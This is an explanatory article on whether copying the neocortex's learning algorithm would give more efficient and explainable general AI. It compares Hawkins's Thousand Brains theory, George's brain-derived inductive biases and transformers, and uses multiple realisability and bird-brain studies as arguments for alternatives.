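# Copying the Neocortex to Build General AI: Efficiency, Explainability and the Alternatives

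## The neocortex, learning algorithms and what it means to copy one

The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. It is central to perception, language and planning, and in humans it makes up about three quarters of the brain. Some researchers want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can learn and do roughly all the intellectual work that people can, by copying how the neocortex computes. They expect such a system to learn from less, cost less to scale and be easier to explain than the neural networks behind today's chatbots. Others think quite different designs can do the same work, and that engineers could make some of them safe. Both positions depend on a view of what in the neocortex is worth copying.

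### The cortical sheet

The sheet is 2 to 4 millimetres thick and has six layers, which differ in the types and density of their neurons. Anatomists also divide its surface into regions with different functions. Those at the back of the head deal mainly with vision, while others handle touch, hearing or the control of movement. About four in five cortical neurons excite the cells they connect to, and the rest inhibit theirs.

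Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025) trace the main connections in the neocortex in *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*. Signals from the senses pass through the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, and arrive in layer 4. Cells there connect to layer 3, which sends output to layer 4 of the next region, and so on up a chain. Fibres from layer 6 run back down the chain. Other layer 6 fibres return to the thalamus. They far outnumber the fibres that drive the thalamic relay cells, and seem to adjust those cells without making them fire. Layer 5 sends commands out of the cortex, to the spinal cord or to the structures that move the eyes.

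The first and second visual regions in this chain both receive input from the retina, so they can work in parallel, and as far as anyone knows every patch of cortex has its own motor output. Hawkins and colleagues therefore call the arrangement a "heterarchy", whereas many models of vision treat it as a strict hierarchy, with simple features at the bottom and whole objects at the top. The neocortex also depends on structures outside it. The hippocampus helps form new memories, the basal ganglia help select actions, and the hypothalamus and brainstem supply drives and rewards, which some researchers think matter more for safety than the cortex does.

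The idea that all this tissue might follow one plan comes from Vernon Mountcastle, a physiologist at Johns Hopkins University. In the 1950s Mountcastle lowered electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. *The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016) recounts that when the electrode went straight down, nearly every neuron it met responded to the same kind of stimulation at the same place on the body. When it went in at 45 degrees, the place shifted gradually. Mountcastle inferred that the cortex contains vertical columns no more than half a millimetre wide. In 1978 he made a much bolder proposal, that columns everywhere do the same sort of processing and that regions differ because their inputs and outputs differ, writing that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex".

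That proposal developed into the hypothesis now called cortical uniformity, which holds that all regions of the neocortex run largely the same algorithm with different settings and inputs. According to Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*, Mountcastle wrote only of a similar "processing function", and Jeff Hawkins turned this into a common algorithm in a 2004 book. Mountcastle's later review, *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997), describes columns as similar within an area but possibly different between areas in their cell types, connections and how they process signals. Many neuroscientists dispute that the column is a basic unit, but a shared algorithm would not require columns, since the same circuit could repeat across the neocortex without clear vertical borders.

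### Levels of description and degrees of imitation

Copying an algorithm is different from copying a circuit. The usual way to distinguish the two comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who explains it in *Vision* (1982) by describing a supermarket cash register at three levels.

The computational level covers what the device does and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the total doesn't depend on the order of the goods or on splitting them into two piles, and returning an item cancels its price. Together, those conditions define addition. The algorithmic level covers how the device does it: a way of writing numbers and a procedure for handling them, such as Arabic numerals added from the right with a carry. Roman numerals would need a different procedure but give the same sum. The implementation level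 covers the physical parts. A child who adds on paper and carries the one may be running the same algorithm as the register, in neurons instead of transistors.

Marr held that the levels constrain one another only loosely, but hardware does favour some algorithms. The brain can add wires easily because they grow individually and in three dimensions, and it has roughly ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells. The computers of Marr's day had about as many connections as logic gates. A brain therefore suits algorithms that do many things at once, and some of these may be a poor fit for a chip.

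We can use these levels to describe how closely a machine imitates a brain. The closest imitation is whole brain emulation, which simulates a brain neuron by neuron and is meant to preserve even the details of implementation that affect its behaviour. A looser approach copies the brain's circuits, with their main cell types, layers and loop through the thalamus. *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) describes one example, the simulation framework Axon, which has model neurons that fire in spikes and a learning rule based on the chemistry of synapses. A still looser approach copies the algorithm but not the neurons. This is usually what "copying" the neocortex means, both in proposals to do it and in the dispute.

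Engineers may instead borrow a single principle from the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated the neuron as a switch that is either on or off, and showed that networks of such switches can calculate. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces artificial neural networks back to that simplification. Engineers may also borrow nothing, since a program can follow a handful of hand-written rules and never lose at noughts and crosses. Marr reports that one such player was a computer built out of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set.

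### The rule and what it produces

Marr's register has addition built in. A machine that learns is harder to describe, because there are two things to describe.

Suppose a shop buys a register with no prices in it. The register stores one number per product, all of them zero at first. It estimates a bill by multiplying each quantity by the product's number and adding up the results. After each sale the cashier types in the true total, and the register changes every number by the same rule:

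new number = old number + ½ × (true total − estimate) × quantity bought

Say an apple costs 2 and a pear costs 3. The first customer buys one of each. The estimate is 0 and the true total is 5, so both numbers rise to 2.5. The second customer buys a single apple. The estimate is now 2.5 and the true total is 2, so the apple's number drops to 2.25. If these two customers keep coming back, the numbers settle at 2 and 3.

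The one-line rule is the **learning algorithm**, and the list of prices is the **learned model**. For a shop with a million products, the rule would still fit on one line, though its step would have to be smaller than ½ to work with large baskets. The model would contain a million numbers, which nobody could work out from the rule alone because they come from the shop. In another shop, the same rule would produce a different list.

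Real networks work on this pattern, with connection strengths, or weights, in place of prices. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that the trained network consists of millions of weights. Students can understand the code, but as of 2019 nobody the two researchers knew felt able to say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. Their explanation is that the network mostly contains information about the world, which is full of particulars. For example, people know that balloons are rubber or foil and that clowns carry them, and no short formula yields those facts.

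Lillicrap and Kording suspect that brains are similar, with rules of development and learning that are far simpler than the connections they produce. The genome can supply at most about six billion bits, much of it redundant or unrelated to the brain, but the information a brain gains from experience has no such compact source.

Marr's levels therefore apply twice, once to the learning process and once to the trained system, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) also notes. Tomaso Poggio, who worked out the levels with Marr, later wanted to add learning as a level above computation. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012), he argues that engineers who know how a machine can learn to recognise objects can reproduce the ability without knowing which procedures the trained machine ends up using. The same applies to the "cortical algorithm", the learning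 and inference procedure that the neocortex supposedly runs throughout. A perfect copy of it would be closer to a newborn's cortex than to an adult's, and after training it, its builders would still have to find out what it had learned.

### How a transformer works

A cortical design would have to compete mostly with large language models, most of which use a network design called the transformer. Such a model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word).

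The model begins by replacing each token with a list of numbers, adjusted to mark the token's position. The lists then pass through a stack of blocks that share a layout but have different weights. Inside a block, attention compares each token's list with those of the tokens before it and scores their relevance. It converts the scores into shares that add up to one and mixes in information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. In "Maria filled the kettle because she", the list for "she" can pick up information from "Maria". A small network then processes each list separately. After the last block, the model converts the last token's list into probabilities for the next token.

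All the weights start out random. To train them, a program feeds in text and checks what probability *p* the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty, or loss, is −ln *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. Backpropagation then does for a deep network what the error term did for the register. It works back from the loss through every block, calculating how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss. The program nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to more text.

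Karpathy's *microgpt* fits the entire procedure into 200 lines of Python. The program learns from a list of 32,000 names. According to the walkthrough *Karpathy's MicroGPT*, it uses 27 symbols, the letters and a marker for where a name begins. A summary on the news site xskill gives the model's size as 4,192 weights. Its loss starts near 3.3, which is about ln 27, the loss from giving all 27 symbols equal probability. After about a minute on a laptop, the loss falls to 2.37, equivalent to typically giving the right symbol a probability of about 1 in 11, and the program prints plausible new names. A commercial chatbot adds billions of weights, trillions of training tokens and a good deal of engineering. Its developers then train it on example answers, and after that by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated behaviour more likely.

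A standard transformer differs from the cortex in several ways. Within a single prediction, its signals travel one way through the layers, whereas cortical regions signal in both directions. In its basic training, it predicts text people have already written and has no sensor to move, while Hawkins and colleagues hold that every cortical column learns by combining sensation with movement. Developers normally freeze the model's weights before the public uses it, but connections in a brain keep changing for life.

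It is less clear how far the learning rules differ. Neuroscientists have often described cortical learning as Hebbian, meaning that a connection strengthens when the cells at both ends are active together. That rule is local and uses nothing like the register's true total. Many scientists have doubted that the brain could carry out backpropagation. But O'Reilly argues that the cortex approximates it through its loop with the thalamus, by comparing a prediction with the outcome that follows within about a fifth of a second. If so, brains and transformers share more at Marr's computational level than their wiring suggests.

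### Two words with several meanings

"Efficient" can refer to data, computation or energy. Data efficiency is about how many examples a system needs. People and animals often need very few, and Poggio has calculated what that might involve. Shifts in position, rotation and size give a single object about 100 million distinguishable images, so a system that had already learned to ignore those changes might need only one example of a new object. Computational efficiency is about how much arithmetic a system performs. Engineers usually measure this in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and need to count training and use separately. Energy efficiency also depends on the hardware, since the same arithmetic can use much more power on one machine than on another. The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts.

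Improving one kind of efficiency need not improve the others. A program might learn from three examples but need a week of computation for each, and a low-power chip can run an algorithm that needs a lot of data.

"Explainable" is just as ambiguous. It generally refers to how well people can work out why a system did what it did and what it would do in other situations. A system's design is legible if people can understand its architecture and learning rule. Its contents are legible if they can tell what the learned numbers stand for. Its behaviour is predictable if they can say in advance how it will act in situations they have not tried. The price-learning register meets all three criteria. A patient reader can follow microgpt's design in an afternoon, but its 4,192 weights have no labels like "pear" to show what they stand for.

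Researchers can predict some of a model's behavior without understanding its internals. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecast that researchers made from the training objective alone. A model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where this shouldn't matter. As predicted, GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, and 17% of the time when it was 29. The forecast gives only a tendency, though, and leaves most of what the model does unexplained.

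### The dispute

Those who favour copying hold that the neocortex runs a general learning algorithm, that people can discover it, and that a machine built on it would be more efficient and explainable than today's networks. Critics reply that other designs can match the neocortex's intelligence without working the same way, and are perhaps more likely to be safe. A third group considers the choice of learning algorithm less important than what goals the finished system would have.

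## The case for copying the neocortex

Researchers who want to copy the neocortex argue for it in different ways, but most of their reasons fit into a chain of five premises. Experiments can test some of these premises now, but the rest can't be settled until someone builds such a machine.

| Premise | Status | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The neocortex produces general intelligence | Empirical | Evidence that other parts of the brain do as much of the work |
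| It does so by repeating one procedure | Empirical | Regions that learn by different rules |
| People can find that procedure, because it is simple | Bet | Decades of searching with no working version |
| Current networks lack the strengths it gives the brain | Empirical, and changing each year | Networks that learn from little data and keep learning in use |
| A machine that repeats it could grow by adding units and show its reasoning | Bet | A large version that stops improving, or whose stored models nobody can read |

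### From the organ to the algorithm

Jeff Hawkins has defended a version of this argument for more than twenty years. He created the PalmPilot handheld computer and in 2005 founded Numenta, a company that studies the neocortex to build machines that work on the same principles. On the 2019 *Jeff Hawkins* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he assigned breathing, walking and emotion to older parts of the brain, and perception, language and mathematics to the neocortex. As evidence, he linked people's abilities in these last three to the size of the human neocortex relative to other mammals'. But this is only a correlation, and the human cerebellum grew too. Birds also solve hard problems without a layered neocortex, although the tissue they use is related to it. *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli, 2020) offers a safer version of the premise by attributing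 flexible intelligence to the neocortex together with the thalamus and hippocampus.

Hawkins has several reasons for believing that the neocortex uses a single procedure. The circuit looks much the same in regions that handle sight, touch and language. The human neocortex expanded within a few million years, which left little time for new mechanisms to evolve but plenty for an old one to be copied. In people born blind, the visual region takes on other work. People also write software, which none of their ancestors did, so they can't have evolved a special circuit for it. This last point shows only that the cortex can learn, which it could also do with several different procedures. The other points bear more directly on whether there is only one.

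The hope that the procedure is simple depends on there being only one. If the same procedure can learn to recognise a face, tie a knot and plan a bridge, it can't rely on special facts about faces or bridges, so it must rely on broad regularities, such as that large things consist of smaller ones. Hawkins said in 2019 that the framework was already clear and that the rest would just take time and effort. But people who want to copy the cortex still disagree about the learning rule, so they have not yet found the procedure. Hawkins said that the brain learns by Hebbian rules and that backpropagation can't happen there, while O'Reilly thinks the cortex approximates backpropagation.

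*A thousand brains* (Hole and Ahmad, 2021), a review in SN Applied Sciences, gives the fullest list of what current networks lack. Kjell Jørgen Hole directed a Norwegian research centre, and Subutai Ahmad was Numenta's vice-president of research. They called most learning algorithms "greedy, brittle, rigid, and opaque", meaning that they need large training sets, often fail when a situation differs slightly from those in training, stop adapting once training ends, and make decisions that people can't easily follow. Their deeper complaint was that AI had no common sense and could not reason abstractly. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, could not have played noughts and crosses without a redesign.

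The deeper complaint is out of date, because a single language model now writes software, translates and proves new theorems. The criticisms "greedy" and "rigid" hold up better, since language models train on trillions of tokens and their weights are then frozen. A model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, but this doesn't change its weights. On a later Microsoft Research podcast, Ahmad and the other participants compared language models with the brain on efficiency, representation and the link between sensing and moving. These are more promising grounds for the premise than abstract reasoning.

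The remaining question is how far a cortical machine could grow. Asked in 2019 whether a machine could have twice a human's intelligence, Hawkins split the question up. He said engineers could make a cortical machine a million times faster than a brain, give it more storage by adding copies of the columns, attach new sensors, or spread it over many places. But he said that whether it would then be more intelligent depended on what they trained it on, so even he did not promise that more columns would be enough.

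### Hawkins: thousands of models and a vote

Hawkins wants to use Mountcastle's cortical column as the repeating unit. In the 2021 *Jeff Hawkins* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said a human neocortex has about 150,000 columns and called each one a complete modelling system. He thinks even a column low in the visual hierarchy can learn whole objects.

A column can do this because its sensor moves. It receives information about what its patch of skin or retina is sensing and how that patch has just moved. The column uses the movement to determine where the sensor now is in a reference frame, an internal coordinate system fixed to the object, and then stores each feature with its location.

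Suppose a column serves one fingertip and has learned a mug, a bowl and a bottle. The finger meets a smooth curved wall, which fits all three. It slides up to a wide rim, which rules out the bottle, then moves around the outside and bumps into a handle, which fits only the mug. With five fingers on the object, five columns start with different evidence and different candidates. Long-range connections let the columns settle on an object that fits all the evidence, perhaps after a single touch.

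Hawkins calls this voting, and he thinks people are conscious only of the result. The eyes jump roughly three times a second, and each jump sends the brain a completely new input, but a water bottle on the table seems to stay where it is.

A column's model also makes predictions. Hawkins compares it to an architect's computer model of a house, which can show the view from a spot where nobody has stood. Similarly, someone who has never held a particular bottle expects its cap to turn and come off. If the cap turns the wrong way, the person is surprised, and the brain corrects the mistake in its model.

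Hawkins expects a machine with this design to grow easily because, if each column can model objects by itself, engineers can add columns without redesigning the existing ones. The design also offers hope that people could read the machine's reasoning, because its map of a mug should have a handle where the mug has one. Hawkins adds that a cortex without the older parts of the brain would have no drives of its own and so no dangerous goals, but other researchers in brain-inspired AI dispute this.

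The hardest step is extending the theory from objects to ideas. Hawkins suggested in 2019 that a mathematical AI might move through mathematical spaces, and that an AI on the internet might move by following links. But if columns are to do algebra the way they recognise mugs, the theory needs to define a location in algebra, which is harder than defining a location on a mug.

### A forecast and seven years of work

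Hawkins used to run the Redwood Neuroscience Institute, where he asked visiting scientists how long it would take to understand the neocortex. They typically said 50 to 100 years, though some said 500 and some said never. When the host of the 2019 interview asked how far off "solving intelligence" was, Hawkins said it was "definitely in an under 20 year time frame" (before mid-2039), provided he could convince other people, including machine-learning researchers, over the next five years that his ideas were right. If he failed, he said, he didn't know how long it would take, but it would not be 50 years.

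The five years ended in 2024. By then, most of the field had put its effort into larger transformers, so Hawkins's condition had not been met. The forecast is hard to score because the 20-year figure depended on that condition and the looser limit runs to 2069.

Hawkins's groups have turned the theory into software. Numenta started the Thousand Brains Project, which is now an independent non-profit partly funded by the Gates Foundation, according to the project's *tbp.monty* page. Its open-source system, Monty, is named after Vernon Mountcastle. The project's *The Legend of Monty* (2025) reviews the team's work since 2021. The team built modules for sensing and learning and a common format for messages between them, then added hierarchy and models of objects that contain other objects. It also tested the system in the real world, held a robot hackathon and began work with ultrasound.

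Similar progress has continued since then. For the first quarter of 2026, the Thousand Brains Project's *Q2 Roadmap and Q1 Review* (2026) reports 197 merged sets of code changes, a working prototype in the physics simulator MuJoCo and better modelling of composite objects. But the team has still been extending the theory to cover things that move. According to the project's *Object Behaviors*, the original theory accounts for how a system learns static structure. The document proposes a way to learn changes, such as a stapler opening or a traffic light changing colour, and recognise them on new objects.

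In the Thousand Brains Project's *2026 and Beyond* (2025), Hawkins listed the 2026 goals as expanding the community, building a platform and adding capabilities. These are sensible goals for a young research system, but far from the "super physicists" he spoke of in a 2019 interview. Hawkins would probably reply that understanding comes in sudden steps, as he said in the same interview. If so, slow years are weak evidence about whether he is right, but they are also no reason to expect the next step soon.

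### Hole and Ahmad: the brain as a requirement

Hole and Ahmad adopt Hawkins's theory and argue that researchers should treat agreement with neuroscience as a strict requirement until they understand intelligence deeply. Six decades of research had brought only limited progress towards general AI, they wrote, which suggested that few of the possible paths lead there. The brain is the only known example of the kind of intelligence they want. They accept that engineers could add mathematical or logical methods to a cortical algorithm, but fear that these would lead to a dead end.

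This is a much stronger demand than borrowing a single principle from the brain, as ordinary neural networks do. Hole and Ahmad want designs that findings in neuroscience could rule out.

Hole and Ahmad's starting point has not held up. Language models have improved greatly since 2021 without meeting the requirement to obey biology. Even in 2021, sixty years without success could have meant that computers were too slow, rather than that nearly every path was wrong. The requirement is also hard to apply, because it doesn't specify which facts about the cortex matter for intelligence, and someone has to decide. Hole and Ahmad themselves don't want machines to share the brain's handicaps, among which they list slow circuits, a limited energy supply and a small skull.

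### George: the right assumptions

Dileep George co-founded Numenta with Hawkins and left to start Vicarious, another AI company. In a 2020 paper written there, he and his colleagues argue that a system learns quickly only if it starts with good assumptions about the world, called inductive biases, and that researchers should look to the brain for them.

Their main support is the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem is about search. Take a finite set of options, and let a function *f* give each one a score from a finite set of possible scores. A search method tries *m* different options and sees the scores *y*₁ to *y*ₘ. For any two methods *a* and *b*,

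Σ P(*y*₁, …, *y*ₘ | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*y*₁, …, *y*ₘ | *f*, *m*, *b*)

where both sums run over every possible function *f*. In words, if all ways of assigning the scores are equally likely, no method has a better chance than any other of finding good ones. A clever search does no better than picking options at random.

A related result covers learning, and a small example shows why it holds. A learner finds out whether each of two mushrooms is edible or poisonous, then has to guess about a third. There are eight ways to label the three mushrooms, and exactly two fit what the learner has seen, one in which the third mushroom is edible and one in which it is poisonous. If all eight are equally likely, every rule for guessing is right half the time.

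Now suppose the learner assumes that all three mushrooms belong to one species and share a label. A single example then determines the other two labels. But the assumption is true in only two of the eight cases, and in the other six the learner will make at least one mistake. More assumptions make learning easier but reduce the number of problems a system can solve. Given this trade-off, George and colleagues want a set of assumptions "specific enough to make learning feasible" but still general enough for a wide range of problems, and they point out that the brain is proof that such a set exists.

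The theorem only partly supports this argument. It does imply that no learner can do well without assumptions. But it gives equal weight to every possible world, and most of those have no patterns. The actual world has plenty, so a learner that assumes little more than that simple patterns are common could do well on a great many real problems. The theorem also doesn't show which assumptions are right or that they must come from a brain. A transformer has some built in, because it applies the same weights at every position in a text, and it may acquire others in training. George and colleagues liken training a network to evolution, which gave the brain its own assumptions. The brain shows that one good set exists, but there could be others.

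The more useful part of their paper is triangulation, their procedure for choosing what to copy. They look for a feature of the brain that matches a regularity in the world and also makes learning or inference easier in a computer. The early visual cortex, for instance, has patches of cells that respond mainly to surfaces, and cells between them that respond mainly to outlines. In the world, an object's shape and surface can vary separately. A program that stores them separately can cover 10,000 combinations with 100 shapes and 100 surfaces, and doesn't have to learn each combination from scratch.

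They treat the brain's feedback connections in the same way. When one object partly covers another, an edge in the image might belong to either. Once a system assigns the edge to the object in front, it should stop counting that edge as evidence about the one behind. Statisticians call this explaining away, and it requires the system to feed back its conclusions about whole objects and revise how it interprets the parts. George and colleagues built these and several other features into a vision model, the Recursive Cortical Network. They designed this single model to recognise objects, separate them from the background, reason about hidden parts and trace curves. Engineers often train a separate network for each of these tasks.

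The last stage of triangulation tests the model on real problems to see whether it learns from little data and handles unfamiliar cases. This testing gives George's version an advantage over Hole and Ahmad's, because each borrowed feature is a separate hypothesis. If one doesn't help, researchers can drop it and keep the rest.

The team's account of common sense is less secure. In their example, people are told that Sally hammered a nail into the floor, then asked whether the nail was vertical or horizontal. People answer "vertical", and George and colleagues think they do this by simulating the scene with their visual and motor systems. Language models trained mainly on text can now answer such questions too, so evidently a system does not need eyes and hands to get the answer. The models may have learned something equivalent to a simulation, or they may manage without one.

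### Airships and aeroplanes

By 2023, George could no longer describe the competition as narrow. In *Welcome to the exciting dirigibles era of AI*, George (2023) compared language models to airships. He observes that many people are surprised to learn that the Hindenburg burned in 1937, more than thirty years after the first aeroplane flew. Airships were still impressive long after the invention of the aeroplane, which would replace them. A post about George's piece on Numenta's forum summed up the airship builders' approach as scaling up, adding power and not worrying much about how natural flight works.

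In this comparison, companies like OpenAI are the zeppelin makers, and brain-based researchers are the Wright brothers. The Wrights' machine was far worse than an airship at first, but the principle behind it could be developed further. An airship stays up because it weighs less than the air it displaces. Each extra tonne of load needs roughly another thousand cubic metres of gas, and a bigger hull is harder to push through the air. An aeroplane gets its lift by moving through the air, so it can carry more on the same wings if it flies faster.

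Airships worked too, so what language models can do today doesn't settle whether George is right to compare the two. His comparison depends on there being some important ability that language models won't reach however large they get. Two candidates are original science and running a company without human help. If language models did both reliably, the comparison would fail. They have already proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, so any limit on their abilities is higher than many people expected in 2023.

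The comparison would also fail if brain-based machines never worked. The Wrights' first flight lasted only 12 seconds, but it demonstrated a new principle. The equivalent would be a small cortical system that did something no language model could, then improved quickly as its builders enlarged it. Alternatively, developers might keep adding parts to language models, such as memory or learning during use, until the distinction between the two approaches stops mattering. Adding wings would not have rescued the airship, but software designs are easier to combine than aircraft designs.

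The history of flight also supports copying loosely. The Wrights learned from birds that twisting the wings could steer an aeroplane, but they tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel, and their aeroplane used propellers instead of flapping its wings. That fits George's method better than Hole and Ahmad's strict requirement. It is also consistent with engineers finding the principles of intelligence without studying brains.

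George now has the means to test his view. In February 2026 he left Google DeepMind to lead AGI research at Astera, an organisation that Jed McCaleb co-founded. McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, promised more than $1 billion over the coming decade. The largest AI companies spend far more, but ten years at this level of funding without a clear result would count against the approach.

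## The case that different architectures can do the same work

People who see no need to copy the neocortex usually accept that it works, but argue that other mechanisms could do the same work. They find support in philosophy, engineering, animal brains and comparisons between neural networks. The strength of their case depends partly on how closely two systems must match to count as doing "the same work".

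### One function, many mechanisms

In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that pain is more likely to be a functional state than a particular state of the brain. By this he meant that what makes a state pain is how it arises from injury, interacts with other mental states and leads to behaviour. If pain were a particular brain state, mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to be in that state whenever they were in pain, although their nervous systems are very different. Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the idea that different physical mechanisms can carry out the same function. Jerry Fodor extended the idea to other sciences in 1974. Economists have laws about money, but money can be a coin, a string of shells or a signature on a cheque, and physics has no category that covers all three. If intelligence is also multiply realisable, systems built differently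 from the neocortex could have it too.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale replied in 1999 that philosophers had made multiple realisability look common by describing minds in less detail than brains. A person and an octopus can both be hungry, but they look for different food in different ways, so a more detailed description would put them in different mental states. Bechtel and Mundale also pointed out that neuroscientists use maps of the monkey brain to work out what parts of the human brain do, which would make little sense if each species had its own mechanism for each function.

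In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro set a strict test: two things count as different ways of doing the same job only if the differences between them affect how they do it. In Shapiro's example, a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design fail the test because the metal makes no difference to how they pull the cork. A corkscrew with one lever and a corkscrew with two wings pass, since they pull it differently. Polger and Shapiro conclude that few of the usual examples from biology pass.

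By this standard, a cortical algorithm running on a chip would be the same mechanism as the neocortex in a different material. A transformer could be a different mechanism that does the same work. Polger and Shapiro's conclusion doesn't rule this out, since engineers may be able to build mechanisms that evolution never produced. Bechtel and Mundale's point about coarse descriptions is harder to answer. "Counting letters" describes what both a person and GPT-4 do, but Ku and colleagues found that GPT-4 did much better when the answer was a common number. People who can count don't make mistakes that depend on how common the answer is.

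### Wings and computation

Engineers often make the same argument with aeroplanes, which fly without flapping. A bird's wing holds the bird up and also pushes it forward. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley designed a flying machine that separated these jobs, with a fixed wing for lift and paddles for thrust. Engineers now calculate the lift of a wing like this:

lift = ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient

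The coefficient depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. The formula has no term for feathers and works for both a gliding gull and an airliner.

But Cayley could leave out flapping because he had worked out what it was for. Nobody has a formula for intelligence, so nobody can be sure which features of the neocortex are needed and which can be left out. An aeroplane also does only one of the things birds do, though on a larger scale. It can't land on a branch, for example. People who compare AI to aircraft therefore have to say which of the brain's abilities they want to reproduce.

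In the essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues more directly from seventy years of AI research that general methods which can use more computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. In chess, programs that searched through enormous numbers of moves beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game, and the same happened in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that used knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Building in human knowledge helped at first, but the improvement levelled off while computers kept getting cheaper. Sutton thinks search and learning are the methods that can keep scaling with computation.

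This counts against giving a machine a detailed account of the world. It may also count against George's approach of borrowing assumptions from the brain, such as storing shapes and surfaces separately, because a large enough network might learn these itself. But a simple cortical learning rule would be a general method, so the lesson doesn't count against it. Hawkins could agree with nearly all of Sutton's essay and still think that the neocortex has the best such method. The lesson doesn't clearly favour language models either. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutton criticised them for relying on what people have written instead of learning from their own experience.

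### What language models could do by December 2026

By December 2026, language models had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, though nobody had designed those models to copy the neocortex. This is the best evidence that other designs can work, because it shows that original mathematics doesn't require a cortical circuit. Anyone who still expects language models to hit a limit has to find it in some other kind of work.

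Steven Byrnes works on the safety of brain-like AI. His *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!*, written no earlier than 2025, describes an AI that writes a business plan, founds a company and builds it up over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue, with no human help. He judges that the language models of the time fell "wildly, comically short" of this. If people were like those models, he writes, we could do small parts of running a company but would need angels to step in repeatedly, assign us tasks and keep the whole project on track.

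Byrnes's claim and these proofs are compatible. Proving a theorem has a definite end, and a computer can check whether the proof is right. A company founder has to keep deciding what to do next for years, often waiting months to learn whether a decision was good. But the proofs make it less safe to assume that abilities missing from one year's models will be missing from the next year's.

Byrnes's second argument is deeper. Human societies developed language, science and a world economy from nothing, and he thinks billions of language models could not do this even in thousands of years, because they can't invent language unless their training data already contains it. A language model's abilities do come partly from the human brains that produced its training text, but mathematicians also learn language and mathematics from other people. A fair comparison would be between a society of people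 and a society of machines that both start without language, and nobody has run that experiment.

### Brains without a layered cortex

Birds may be an example of a second natural design for intelligence. They have no layered neocortex, and their last common ancestor with mammals lived about 320 million years ago. Yet crows count and use tools, ravens plan ahead, and chickadees keep track of tens of thousands of hidden seeds, according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025). In it, the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün says that a bird with a 10-gram brain does "pretty much the same" as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. The review *The Functioning of a Cortex without Layers* also credits birds with causal reasoning, and infers that bird and mammal brains must carry out similar operations though they are organised differently.

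Birds would be a weaker example if they had inherited their circuits from the same ancestor as mammals. Harvey Karten proposed that they had, after tracing connections in the 1960s in a part of the bird forebrain called the dorsal ventricular ridge and finding that they resembled those of the neocortex. *Functional constraints in the evolution of brain circuits* calls his proposal the "equivalent cell hypothesis". A few decades later, Luis Puelles compared embryos and found that the ridge and the neocortex grow from different areas, which suggested that they had evolved separately.

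Two studies published in Science in February 2025 combined these approaches. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, studied a three-station circuit found in mammals, birds and reptiles. One group of neurons receives signals from the thalamus, the next combines them, and the last sends the result to other parts of the brain. To learn when each station forms, the team injected chick embryos at three points in development with a chemical that marks newly made neurons. In the chick's ridge, the receiving neurons form first. In the mouse cortex, other neurons form before the receiving neurons, and many of the combining neurons form last. The team concluded that the circuits evolved separately and came to work in a similar way.

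*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025) compared the cell types of chickens, mice and reptiles. Birds share most of their types of inhibitory neuron with the other animals. Only a few of their types of excitatory neuron had close counterparts in mammals, according to the University of the Basque Country's *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals*. Zaremba summed up the result for Quanta Magazine: "You can build the same circuits from different cell types."

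These findings count against treating every feature of the neocortex as essential, as Hole and Ahmad's strict requirement might. An animal can reason without six layers or most of the cortex's excitatory cell types. But if evolution arrived at a similar circuit twice, the circuit may be worth copying. A 2020 study in Science by Martin Stacho, Güntürkün and others adds evidence that it did, by showing that the bird forebrain is more like a neocortex than it looks. They used polarised light to trace nerve fibres in pigeon brains and found that fibres in the sensory regions cross at right angles, much as they do in the columns and layers of the cortex.

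The resemblance may have other causes, since birds and mammals both build their brains from neurons, feed them through a thalamus and share some of the DNA that controls their development. Maria Tosches, who studies brain evolution at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that there are only limited ways to produce an intelligent brain, "at least within vertebrates". Octopuses solve puzzles and unscrew jars with brains that look nothing like ours, though they are still made of neurons. Engineers have even more freedom, because a chip doesn't have to develop from an embryo. The 2025 studies also compared how circuits form and which cells they contain, not how they learn, so we don't know whether birds run the same learning algorithm as mammals.

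### Do different networks represent the world alike?

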